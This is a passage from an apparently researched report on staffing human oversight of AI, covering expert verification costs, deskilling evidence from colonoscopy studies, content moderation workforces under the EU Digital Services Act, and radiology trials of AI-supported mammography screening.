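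When a lawyer corrects an AI-written contract, the correction can become training data that helps the next system do without the lawyer, a problem known as the "codifier's curse". Lawyers as a group might do better to withhold their corrections, but one lawyer who refuses gains nothing if another accepts the fee. The experts Mercor recruits are in the same position.

The model predicts that companies will still hire experts, but will use them where mistakes are expensive for the company, such as in healthcare, finance and defence. Even there, the experts will check only samples, and elsewhere many systems will run unchecked. For example, a hospital that could be sued over a missed cancer would keep its checkers, but an employer whose rejected applicants rarely discover the reason might not, even if the law required the same competence of both.

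More accurate AI doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Flow-by-Flow* gives the example of an agency that reviews applications to sell new products. If AI triples the number of applications and better screening halves the agency's error rate, the number of harmful approvals still rises by half. The paper also cites Bastani and Cachon, who found that a company has to pay supervisors more to stay vigilant as the AI gets better.

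### How convincing is the model?

Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, praised the paper's ideas in the newsletter *Import AI 447* but wondered whether parts were "theory slop". Clark thought the economic theory read like AI-generated text and seemed to be included more for show than to support the argument, though there was no way to be sure. Catalini and colleagues thank four AI models for help with the manuscript. That doesn't make the equations wrong, but they aren't evidence that the predictions are true.

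A more serious problem is how the model defines verification. Once a computer can do a check, for example by running a test on a piece of code, the model reclassifies it from human verification to ordinary automated work. Human verification is then more or less defined as the checking that machines can't do yet, so it's hardly surprising that it remains expensive. Staffing needs depend on how much of this work will be left, which can't be calculated from the equations without data.

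In some fields, people may need to do very little of the checking. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes a project in which AI systems wrote software and hardware designs, along with mathematical proofs that they were correct. A small, trusted program checked every proof. The author found this checking worth doing because nobody could have used the output at that speed without it. This is one enthusiast's account of one project. The method also requires an exact definition of "correct", which engineers can write for a circuit but nobody has for a good job applicant.

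*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that AI can now produce mathematics papers much faster than people can referee them, so checking has become the bottleneck. The notes describe OSVerify, an AI checker meant to reduce the human effort. Its designers want it to reject as many wrong solutions as possible while rejecting less than a small, fixed share of correct ones. If it works, referees will have fewer bad papers to read. Catalini and colleagues would warn that a checker with the same blind spots as the system it checks can create false confidence.

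Their model also assumes that automation keeps getting cheaper and spreads widely. They cite an opposing view from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to raise productivity by less than 0.53% over ten years because many tasks depend on context and have no objective measure of success. If Acemoglu is right, junior jobs will disappear more slowly and companies will have longer to adapt. AI's progress since that estimate makes it look too low, though companies still have to adopt AI systems even after those systems can do the work.

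### Are junior jobs disappearing?

The main evidence for the missing junior loop is a 2025 study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who found a 16% relative decline in employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Murray's MIT article about the model, *Seeing real value from AI*, describes this as a fall of around 16%, but the figure compares these workers with others in less exposed jobs. If employment in the comparison group grew by 10%, for example, an 8% fall in the exposed group would produce a relative decline of about 16%.

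The pattern is consistent with an effect of AI. According to Catalini and colleagues, the declines were concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to replace work, while employment was stable or growing where AI mainly supports human judgement. But AI use was not randomly assigned across occupations, so other causes could have contributed. Software companies, which employ many young people in exposed jobs, hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back as interest rates rose. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, who studied Danish workers up to 2024, found almost no effect of AI chatbots on earnings or hours. Denmark may have been behind the US, or its labour market may work differently.

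Fewer young people are also choosing to study computing. US undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science fell by more than 12% in autumn 2026 and by 18% over two years, according to the National Student Clearinghouse, while undergraduate enrolment as a whole rose slightly. Graduate enrolment in the field fell by 27% over the same two years. Press reports attribute the decline to AI and the loss of entry-level programming jobs, which is plausible, but enrolment figures don't record students' reasons. Visa rules may matter too, because many graduate students in American computing come from abroad.

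Smaller computing classes will affect oversight only once they graduate. Most students who start a four-year degree in 2026 will finish in 2030, when the AI Act's first high-risk rules will already apply. Fewer computing graduates would then mean fewer people who can explain how a ranking system works, but wouldn't directly reduce the number of doctors or recruiters.

Even where universities produce enough graduates, they need somewhere to learn the job. In the growth model in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025), people are novices for one period and experts for the next, and novices acquire expert skill only by working alongside an expert. Much of that skill is tacit, meaning experts can't fully put it into words, so a textbook can't teach it. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) points out that cash machines and office software took over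 particular tasks but left other ways into an occupation, whereas AI often takes over the beginner's work itself. These works explain how a shortage could arise but don't measure one.

A company can easily miss a coming shortage of qualified overseers while its current experts are still working. An employer that stops hiring junior recruiters in 2027 may still have excellent overseers in 2032, because the recruiters who once read every application are still there. The shortage begins when they retire and their replacements have only ever seen the 50 applicants the software ranked highest for each opening.

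### Do experts lose their skills?

Experts may also get worse at their work if they use AI every day. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI software can mark possible growths on the screen. A doctor who can find growths without the software is better able to notice one it misses, so the unaided detection rate is a reasonable measure of the skill oversight needs.

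Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published the study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology* in 2025. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, the researchers looked back at 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors had done without the software at four Polish centres. Some took place in the three months before the centres introduced it, and the rest in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the earlier colonoscopies and 22.4% of the later ones.

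That means doctors detected a growth in six fewer patients out of every hundred. The review describes this as an early signal, because the researchers couldn't randomly assign doctors to use AI and covered only short periods in one country. The patients might have differed before and after, or something else in the clinics might have changed. The margin of error is also wide, and the fall could plausibly be from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

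A larger trial in Norway found no lasting loss (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted how often the doctors found a growth of at least five millimetres, so the Norwegian percentages aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

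| Doctors | Before AI | Using AI | Later, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | Not compared | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first and last phases for either group. The software clearly helped inexperienced doctors while it was on, but they showed no measurable improvement in skill after it was turned off.

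The two studies can both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their work without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using the software. That would reassure a hospital that plans to switch its AI off, but most hospitals that buy such software intend to keep using it, so their situation is closer to that of the Polish doctors.

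The Norwegian result is also less certain than its size suggests, because the study included only 13 doctors, and three of the seven inexperienced ones did only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error allows for a drop from 28.3% to about 23%, which would be nearly as large in relative terms as the Polish drop. Three of the six experienced doctors did worse at the end and three did better.

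Some results for trainees are hopeful. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI later performed better than conventionally trained ones, but the study included only six doctors. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection rates without AI did not fall after clinics introduced it. However, doctors gain experience over three years, which could hide a loss of skill.

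AI might also replace some of the practice that junior jobs used to provide. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026), a press release about Catalini's work, suggests that simulated practice could compress years of experience into months. A trainee recruiter could work through a thousand invented applications with planted errors and learn immediately which ones they had missed, whereas in a real job they might never find out. But Catalini and colleagues argue that simulation can bring people only up to the level of existing knowledge, because a machine could also learn any task that a computer can simulate perfectly. Trainees would still need real cases to learn how to handle unfamiliar ones, where an overseer is most useful.

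## What happened when online platforms hired reviewers by the thousand?

Around 2009, a team of 12 people decided which posts Facebook should remove. By 2020 about 15,000 people did this work for Facebook and Instagram, most of them employed by outside contractors, according to *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?* (Barrett, 2020), a report for New York University's Stern business school. Platforms can evidently recruit thousands of these reviewers, known as content moderators, within a few years, but they have had more trouble keeping them and getting accurate decisions from them.

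### From a flag to an appeal

A post comes up for moderation when software flags it or a user reports it. Software settles many of these cases by itself. The others go into queues, which a platform may sort by subject, such as pornography or terrorism, or by urgency. A moderator opens the next item, compares it with the platform's rules, and leaves it up, deletes it or covers it with a warning. The person who posted it can appeal. Users in the EU who lose the appeal can take the dispute to an independent body, whose decisions don't bind the platform, according to Courthouse News.

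One item can take up several people's time. Meta's software flagged a video of a speech in Pakistan's parliament 45 times. Two reviewers then reached opposite conclusions, and in-house specialists decided the video broke no rule. Meta asked its Oversight Board, a panel of outsiders, to confirm their decision.

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) allows a platform to use software to find, judge and remove a post without human review, as long as the platform tells the user that it used automation. The DSA requires human involvement only if the user complains, in which case qualified staff must supervise the decision on the complaint.

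### Three million items a day

Barrett estimated that Facebook's moderators made 300,000 mistakes a day. Users and software were flagging more than three million items daily, and Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, had admitted in 2018 that moderators got more than one case in ten wrong. The estimate combines this 2018 error rate with a 2020 volume and assumes that a person decided every item, so moderators made fewer mistakes if software decided some of them.

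If the 15,000 moderators each worked 1,600 hours a year, three million items a day would have left them about 79 seconds per item, or some 365 items per eight-hour shift. Dividing the daily items by the whole workforce gives 200 each, or 2.4 minutes per item, but that assumes everyone works 365 days a year.

Christopher Gray, who moderated Facebook posts in Dublin for a contractor, told Barrett that the target was even shorter, at 30 to 60 seconds per item, or 600 to 800 items a shift. Facebook said its contractors didn't enforce quotas and encouraged reviewers to take the time they needed. If Gray's account is right, the average time per item across the whole workforce can be about twice what reviewers in a busy queue get.

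Facebook had about 1,000 moderators for more than a billion users in 2013, and by 2020 it had one for every 160,000 users. Barrett still recommended doubling the number of moderators so that they could spend longer on difficult cases. Most public figures since then come from reports that the DSA requires, which cover the EU and can't be compared directly with Barrett's worldwide total.

### How often are the decisions wrong?

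*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms Under the Digital Services Act* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines the first transparency reports to use a common EU template, which cover the second half of 2025. Seven of the eight social media platforms studied reported accuracy above 90% for their own software, and Facebook and Instagram reported 100%, presumably after rounding.

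Accuracy is a poor measure here because nearly all posts are harmless. Suppose 1,000 posts in a million break the rules, and software removes 520 of them along with 22 harmless ones. The software has judged 99.95% of the posts correctly but missed almost half of those that broke the rules. These proportions match Facebook's other figures, which were a precision of 96% (the share of removed posts that broke the rules) and a recall of 52% (the share of rule-breaking posts that the software caught).

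| Platform | Precision | Recall | User complaints that led to a reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 97.6% | 93.8% | 46.2% |
| Snapchat | 94% | 95% | 11.8% |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 86.4% | 0.15% | 9.6% (all complaints) |

The last column comes from Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, which analyses the same round of reports. YouTube's recall of 0.15% is hard to believe, especially as the company claims 99.96% for advertisements. Trujillo and colleagues question whether the two figures measure the same thing.

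Platforms often reverse their moderation decisions when users complain. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that they reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed. In the second half of 2025, by Maynard's count, they reversed their decisions in 39.1% of 45.3 million complaints. That count includes online shops such as SHEIN, which reversed 93.5%, and leaves out Google Search, which received 17.8 million complaints and published no outcomes.

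TikTok's 46.2% covers only decisions that users chose to contest, so it doesn't show how often its decisions were wrong overall. TikTok reported about 259 million actions on its own initiative for breaches of its rules, and it reversed about 7.1 million decisions after complaints, equal to 2.8% of that number. The EU's public database contains only 169 million such actions by TikTok, which would raise the share to 4.2%. Both shares leave out wrong decisions that users never contested.

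Handling complaints alone is a large job. TikTok decided 15.4 million complaints in six months, equal to about 6% of the number of actions it reported. An organisation that had planned for 2% would have needed three times the expected complaints staff. If a person spent one minute on each complaint, TikTok would need about 320 full-time equivalents. At five minutes, it would need about 1,600, which is more than 40% of the roughly 3,700 moderators it had for the EU.

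Very few users take their disputes to an outside body. Those bodies decided only 7,770 disputes in the same half-year, and ruled against the platform in 85.5% of them. MLex's *Most content-moderation decisions were overturned by EU appeals body, report finds* (2025) reports that one of them, Appeals Centre Europe, overturned more than three-quarters of the decisions it considered. Users with strong cases are probably more likely to go to an outside body. The centre also complained that platforms cooperated inconsistently, so it may have decided some disputes without hearing the platform's side.

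Figures on automation are even less reliable. TikTok classed 91% of the decisions it sent to the EU database as fully automated. Facebook and Instagram classed none of theirs that way, although their own reports describe extensive automation. X said it handled nearly all of its cases without automation and on the day the post appeared, a claim Trujillo and colleagues call implausible. Anyone using the database to estimate how many people these companies need would get very different answers depending on the platform.

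### Languages with almost nobody

According to Kroet (2024), in *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight but lacks Maltese and Irish experts*, TikTok had 6,354 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2024, but none dedicated to Maltese or Irish. Many speakers of both languages also post in English, so the gap may affect fewer people than it seems to. Such gaps are harder to excuse elsewhere. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms*, a study of six platforms, found that the smaller platforms leave millions of EU users without any moderator for their national language.

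The Media Leader reports that X had one moderator for Bulgarian, in which people posted about 92,000 times a day. A moderator reading 100 posts an hour would cover 800 in a shift, less than 1% of the total, and nobody would read any on that person's days off. X had about as many moderators for Italian, which had 78 times as many posts. YouTube did better, giving most of the languages it covered more moderators relative to their content than it gave English.

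Adding up the moderators listed for each language makes the workforce look larger than it is, because a person who speaks three languages can be counted three times. Meta listed all of its moderators as proficient in English, though only 4% worked exclusively in English.

*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) estimates what such staffing levels can achieve. Native speakers labeled a sample of 540,000 tweets, in eight languages and from four English-speaking countries, drawn from every public tweet posted on one day in September 2022. About 0.29% were hateful. Five months later, 80% of the hateful tweets were still online, and Twitter had been barely more likely to remove them than harmless ones.

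The researchers then simulated a better system. Software ranked the tweets by how hateful they seemed and how much attention they were getting, and moderators worked down the list. The number of tweets they could clear in a day was:

*tweets cleared = moderators × tweets read per hour × hours worked ÷ reviewers per tweet*

Tonneau and colleagues took the number of moderators from X's 2023 report to the EU and assumed that 31% of their work concerned hate speech. A moderator who reads 100 tweets an hour for eight hours a day can clear about 267 a day if three people read each tweet. At that rate, the staff could prevent an average of 24.5% of users' engagement with hateful tweets across six languages. English, French and German did reasonably well, but Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese had so few moderators that the effect was close to zero.

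The result for those three languages may be too pessimistic if X had other staff, not counted in its EU report, who dealt with posts from Latin America or the Middle East. But the simulation also assumes that moderators remove every hateful tweet they read before anyone else sees it, whereas real moderators would miss some.

On these estimates, Twitter could have afforded more moderators. Preventing 80% of engagement with hateful tweets in German would have cost about $21 million a year, which Twitter could easily have paid. Doing the same in all eight languages would have cost 7.9% of its 2021 revenue. The simulation doesn't cover whether Twitter could have found enough moderators.

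### When YouTube sent its reviewers home

In March 2020 the pandemic closed moderators' offices. Facebook, YouTube and Twitter worried about security and privacy if people reviewed posts at home, so they relied more on software and warned that it would make mistakes. This was a natural experiment in removing human reviewers, though a messy one. YouTube's transparency reports give these approximate figures:

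| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Removals that users appealed | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated after an appeal | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

The first column is close to normal, since YouTube had removed 5.9 million videos in the last quarter of 2019. While the reviewers were away, removals nearly doubled and reinstatements roughly quadrupled. Users appealed about the same share of removals as before, just under 3%, but won their appeals twice as often. As a result, YouTube reinstated about 14 of every 1,000 removed videos, up from about 7.

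The difference reflects more than the value of human review. While it was short of reviewers, YouTube chose to remove too much rather than too little, and it could have set its software to remove less. People also used the site differently during lockdowns, and the first quarter includes the last two weeks of March, when the change had already begun. The appeals figures don't show how many harmful videos the software missed.

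A platform without enough reviewers can miss posts that need action and remove others by mistake. After losing reviewers, Facebook reported that it had acted on fewer posts about suicide and self-injury because it had fewer people to review them. Barrett describes how its software also removed posts by volunteers who were sewing masks for hospitals, having mistaken them for profiteers.

YouTube began bringing more of its reviewers back in September 2020.

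### A job that people leave

Gray earned €12.98 an hour in Dublin in 2017, after eight days of training. Clifford Jeudy earned about $16 an hour at a Facebook contractor in Florida. Neither job required a professional qualification, so the platforms could hire quickly.

Gray lasted nine months and a colleague, Sean Burke, about a year. The contractor dismissed both for allegedly missing its accuracy targets. Two cases are too few to estimate a turnover rate, and the DSA doesn't require platforms to publish how long their moderators stay. But if a company's 15,000 moderators stayed for one year on average, it would have to recruit and train 15,000 people every year to keep the same number.

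Moderators also see disturbing material. Gray and Burke described videos of murders and child sexual abuse, and said that doctors had diagnosed them with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit brought on behalf of more than 10,000 current and former American moderators, without admitting wrongdoing. Accenture, another contractor, asked staff to sign a form acknowledging that the work could lead to PTSD.

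There is little research on how common such harm is. Ruth Spence and colleagues surveyed 213 moderators for a study published in 2024, and found that those who more often saw distressing material reported more psychological distress. But they questioned people only once, so they couldn't tell whether the work had caused the distress, and moderators who had already quit were probably harder to reach. In Kenya, a psychiatrist diagnosed PTSD in more than 140 former Facebook moderators. The moderators were suing Meta and its contractor, so the diagnoses are evidence of serious harm to them but don't show how common PTSD is among moderators in general.

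Barrett argues that the material itself causes the harm and would affect direct employees too, but that contractors tend to provide worse care. Former moderators described care that included yoga, breathing exercises and finger painting. Cognizant, which ran the Florida site, said it had counsellors there 12 hours a day, seven days a week.

### Fewer moderators in 2025 and 2026

TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2026, according to Social Media Today, 41% fewer than two years earlier. The latest figure is 64 higher than the previous one, so the decline happened earlier. The EU's new reporting template may have changed who counts as a moderator, but it's unlikely to explain a drop of 2,600 people. Meanwhile, TikTok's user base grew to 189 million a month. Software now makes 94.1% of its removals in the EU without human review.

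TikTok planned to close a moderation team of about 150 people in Berlin in 2025, and it put several hundred jobs at risk in London. It said it was concentrating the work in fewer places and that better technology made moderation faster and spared people from seeing graphic material. It could also cite its precision, the share of automated decisions that turned out to be correct, which Social Media Today gives as 97.6%.

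The Berlin moderators went on strike and complained that they had trained the machines that were replacing them, an example of the "codifier's curse". In Britain, the Communication Workers Union called the AI systems immature, and Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee, warned that the cuts could put users at risk. EFF, an American digital rights group, holds that automation should help human moderators, not replace them.

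Meta's cuts are harder to attribute to AI. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the US and said its software would concentrate on serious violations, leaving lesser ones until a user reported them. Meta said it had been removing too much. It estimated that one or two in every ten removals in December 2024 had been mistakes, no better than the error rate Zuckerberg gave in 2018. A contractor in Barcelona then laid off about 2,000 people after losing Meta's business, but Meta said it had moved the work elsewhere.

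Meta also moderates less. The Danish Ministry of Higher Education and Science's *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* cites a study by the campaign group Digitalt Ansvar, which found that Meta reduced moderation on Instagram in the EU by 74% during 2025 after changing its policies. A platform that forbids less content needs fewer reviewers, even if its software has not improved.

Tonneau and colleagues provide the best evidence against leaving hate speech to software alone. Every system they tested, including GPT-5.1, a general-purpose model from late 2025, either missed much of the hate speech or flagged many harmless tweets, often because it confused rudeness with hatred. Newer models may well do better, but the people labelling the tweets agreed with one another only moderately, so it isn't always clear what a correct decision would be. The same software was good at ranking tweets, though.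 Half of the hateful ones were in the top 3.2% of its list, where a small staff could have found them.

Regulators can do little about the job cuts themselves, because the DSA sets no minimum number of moderators. The European Commission's first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for breaking transparency rules.

### What carries over to other kinds of oversight

TikTok had thousands of moderators but none dedicated to Maltese. Similarly, a hospital group could employ 200 overseers and have nobody who can judge an AI system's reading of a child's heart scan. Regulators who collect staffing figures should therefore ask for them by specialty as well as in total.

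Appeals will probably work less well in hiring or lending than on social media. A user can see that a video has disappeared, and the platform can restore it within seconds. A rejected applicant rarely learns of a mistake, so an employer that receives few complaints shouldn't conclude that its system makes few errors.

The professions can't recruit overseers as quickly as platforms recruited moderators. Platforms could replace a moderator who left after nine months because they needed only days to train a new one, whereas a hospital that lost a gastroenterologist would need someone with at least nine years of training. Most overseers should be easier to retain than moderators because they won't have to watch footage of murders, though a recruiter who has only 30 seconds to review each application might also leave quickly.

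TikTok cut its EU moderators by two-fifths while the Digital Services Act (DSA) was in force. The public knows this only because the DSA makes the largest platforms publish how many moderators they have. The AI Act's oversight rules don't require employers to publish how many overseers they have, so similar cuts to the staff who oversee AI in hiring or lending could go unnoticed.

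## What does radiology show about relying on scarce experts?

British radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images, spend an average of 5.8 years in specialist training after medical school and their first years of hospital work. Radiologists need a licence, are personally responsible for their reports, and in many hospitals already read scans alongside approved AI software. Radiology is therefore probably the closest existing example of what the AI Act will require of hospitals from August 2028. The comparison isn't exact, because a radiologist examines the scan as well as the software's output, while a recruiter using AI may see little more than a score.

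### More scans than people to read them

In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because software would outperform them within five years. Ten years later the UK is short of 2,313 full-time-equivalent consultant radiologists, or 32% of the number it needs, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*. The shortfall was 29% a year earlier, and the college expects it to reach 40% by 2030.

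Every department in the country answered the census, so the staff counts are reliable. The shortfall is more debatable because it depends on how many radiologists the college thinks safe care requires, and the college campaigns for more.

Complex scans, mainly CT and MRI, grew by an average of 5.9% a year between 2020 and 2025, while the number of consultant radiologists grew by 3.9% a year. Over five years, that adds up to about 10% more complex scans per radiologist. The gap was wider in the latest year, when complex scans in England grew by 9% and the number of consultants in the UK grew by 4.3%.

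The shortage is uneven. Teaching hospitals lack 30% of the radiologists they need and small acute hospitals lack 43%. Radiologists also can't easily stand in for one another, since a bowel specialist is unlikely to be able to cover fully for a brain specialist. The differences between countries are larger still. The UK has 10.3 radiologists per 100,000 people, the EU has 12.7 and Sweden has 27.

About 11 doctors apply for each British radiology training place, but 38% of departments had a recruitment freeze in 2025. Meanwhile, the health service spent £362 million on overtime, temporary staff and outside reporting companies, enough to pay 3,033 full-time consultants. The Royal College of Radiologists estimates that three in ten of the health service's radiologists also work part-time for those companies, so a hospital that sends its scans away may be paying the same doctors to read them.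 A bank or an employer that contracts out its AI oversight could likewise end up paying the same people through a contractor.

### Why AI hasn't reduced the need

Three-quarters of British radiology departments use AI, and 58% use it to help interpret images. Among departments that use it for interpretation, nearly three-quarters noticed no change in workload, 13% reported a decrease and 15% an increase. Some of the tools were new, so their benefits may come later. But one radiologist told the Royal College of Radiologists that AI slows reporting of urgent stroke scans, because the radiologist has to check the software's answer, often decides it is wrong, and then has to explain this in the report. This is oversight work that nobody had to do before the hospital bought the software.

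Reporting takes up 48% of a consultant radiologist's time. The rest goes on meetings about patients, teaching, advice to other doctors and administration. Software that halved the time needed for every report would free about a quarter of the working week, and current tools save far less than that.

The shortage continues mainly because doctors keep ordering more scans. The population is growing and ageing, new clinical guidelines add scans at various stages of treatment, and doctors have become less willing to take risks. The number of CT scans ordered by English emergency departments doubled between 2016/17 and 2023/24, although attendances per head stayed level. The college suspects that some of these scans replace a physical examination or a senior doctor's opinion. AI can also add to the workload, because some AI tools speed up scanners, which then produce more images for somebody to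 read.

### What speed does to accuracy

Robert McDonald and colleagues (2015) found that radiologists at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, had to interpret 2.9 CT and MRI images per minute of the working day in 1999 and 16.1 in 2010, or one every three to four seconds. The number of scans less than doubled over that time, but each scan came to contain several times as many images. Radiologists scroll through the images like frames of a film, so the pace is less reckless than it sounds, and the study didn't measure mistakes.

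Evgeniya Sokolovskaya and colleagues (2015) asked five radiologists to report 12 abdominal CT scans each at their normal speed and 12 at twice that speed. The radiologists missed something major in 6 of 60 scans at normal speed and in 16 of 60 at double speed. Four of the five did worse when they hurried. Because the experiment included only five people and 22 misses, it is much better evidence that rushing increases major misses than of the size of the increase.

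Larger studies of ordinary work had similar findings. Tarek Hanna and colleagues (2018) examined 2.9 million scans read for an American teleradiology company and found that errors were associated with longer and busier shifts. Vladimir Ivanovic and colleagues (2023) compared brain and spine reports that contained errors with reports that didn't, and found that errors were also more common on busy shifts and at weekends. Busy shifts may bring sicker patients and harder scans, so workload may not explain the whole difference.

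The best evidence against a steady loss of attention comes from English breast screening. Sian Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2024) followed 360 professionals who read mammograms (breast X-rays) from more than a million women, in batches averaging about 30 cases. As the readers worked through a batch, they got faster and raised fewer false alarms, and they kept finding cancers just as reliably. Experienced readers on short batches apparently avoid the decline that Mackworth's wartime volunteers showed within 30 minutes. This is useful for planning overseers' working days, but the study provides little evidence about performance in the sixth hour of a shift.

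### Following the AI too much, or too little

Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion and showed them suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had invented the suggestions and made 12 of them wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct rating.

| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
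|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these cases wrong. A rating can be wrong by only one step, so not every wrong rating would have meant a missed cancer.

Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues (2023) showed radiologists chest X-rays with and without predictions from an AI system that was more accurate than most of the radiologists. Access to the predictions didn't improve their diagnoses on average. Diagnoses got better when the AI's predictions were confident and worse when they were uncertain.

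Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own opinion. They also treated it as independent evidence, although it was based on the same image. If a shadow on an X-ray leads both the doctor and the software to the same error, their agreement proves very little but still makes the doctor more confident. The researchers calculate that unless training can correct these mistakes, hospitals would do best to give each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and seldom to a radiologist assisted by AI, which is a problem for laws that rely on the combination.

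The results may differ partly because Dratsch's radiologists began with ten correct suggestions in a row, which gave them reason to trust the later ones. A later analysis of 140 radiologists by Feiyang Yu and colleagues (2024) found that years of experience, specialty and familiarity with AI didn't reliably predict who would benefit from AI help. The AI's errors mattered more, because they made the radiologists perform worse.

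### The Swedish trial

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram (double reading), so breast screening is a good place to test whether software can save expert time. The strongest evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to either AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how the trial worked.

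The software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of them at each level. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. For the riskiest 1%, radiologists were told to call the woman back for further tests unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. The software could also mark suspicious spots on the image, but radiologists were supposed to read the image before switching the marks on. This only partly guards against automation bias, because they could see the risk score from the start.

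The final results are in Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*.

| | AI-supported | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

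With AI, the radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 76 more cancers. Some of those extra cancers might never have harmed anyone, so the trial's main measure was interval cancers, those diagnosed after a normal result and before the next screening is due. The AI group had 12% fewer, but the margin of error runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. That narrowly rules out an increase of 20%, which was the trial's aim. It doesn't show that AI prevents interval cancers, and Gommers acknowledges, in a comment quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2026), that the trial wasn't designed to show superiority.

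The trial had only 16 radiologists, and 11 of them read more than 5,000 screening examinations a year. They all worked in one part of Sweden, a country with more than twice as many radiologists per head as the UK. A hospital with less practised readers may not get the same result from having only one of them read a mammogram. The trial also needed people in reserve, because the software failed on 342 women's mammograms and radiologists gave those the usual double reading.

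The 44% reduction in readings saved less staff time than one might expect, because screening radiologists read quickly. In the German study described below, they averaged about 50 seconds per mammogram. At that pace, the 48,444 readings that the Swedish radiologists avoided would have taken about 670 hours, or 0.4 of a full-time post for a year.

England screens roughly two million women a year. The same saving per woman would free about 16 full-time posts in England, or 50 if each reading took three times as long, against a national shortfall of 2,313. This estimate leaves out group discussions and follow-up tests, but any savings from those would have to be enormous to change the conclusion. So the best evidence for AI comes from a task that takes up rather little of the profession's time. The college's headline on EDITH, a British trial of AI in breast screening planned for nearly 700,000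 women, is *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*.

### The German study

PRAIM, the German study, covered more women than MASAI but had a weaker design. It followed 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). Some of the researchers worked for Vara, the Berlin company that makes the software.

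Two radiologists still read every mammogram. The software labelled 57% of mammograms "normal". If it rated a mammogram highly suspicious but the radiologist had judged it harmless, it showed an alert prompting the radiologist to look again. The AI group included every woman for whom at least one of the two radiologists had used the software.

The radiologists chose when to use the AI program, which made the two groups hard to compare. Some used it for the mammograms labelled normal and went back to their old program for the difficult ones, partly because the old one had better zoom. The AI group therefore contained too many easy cases. After a statistical correction, the radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and called back about the same share of women. The uncorrected figures were 6.4 and 6.0, so more than half of the difference depends on the correction.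 The correction held up when the researchers tested it in several ways, but a randomised trial wouldn't have needed it.

The alerts show professionals overruling AI in ordinary work. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, slightly under half. Doctors later confirmed cancer in 204 of the women whose alerts were accepted. Nobody knows yet how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were also correct, because a missed cancer may take two or three years to become apparent.

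Radiologists also spent less time on mammograms that the software labeled "normal", a median of 16 seconds compared with 30 seconds for those without a label or an alert. In the AI group, they found 20 cancers among 154,891 mammograms that the software classified as normal, or 1.3 per 10,000. In the other group, they found 25 among 107,164, or 2.3 per 10,000. The label may have made radiologists less watchful. The difference could also be due to chance, since there were so few cancers, or to sorting, since radiologists chose which cases to read in which program.

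### The second reader and the last one

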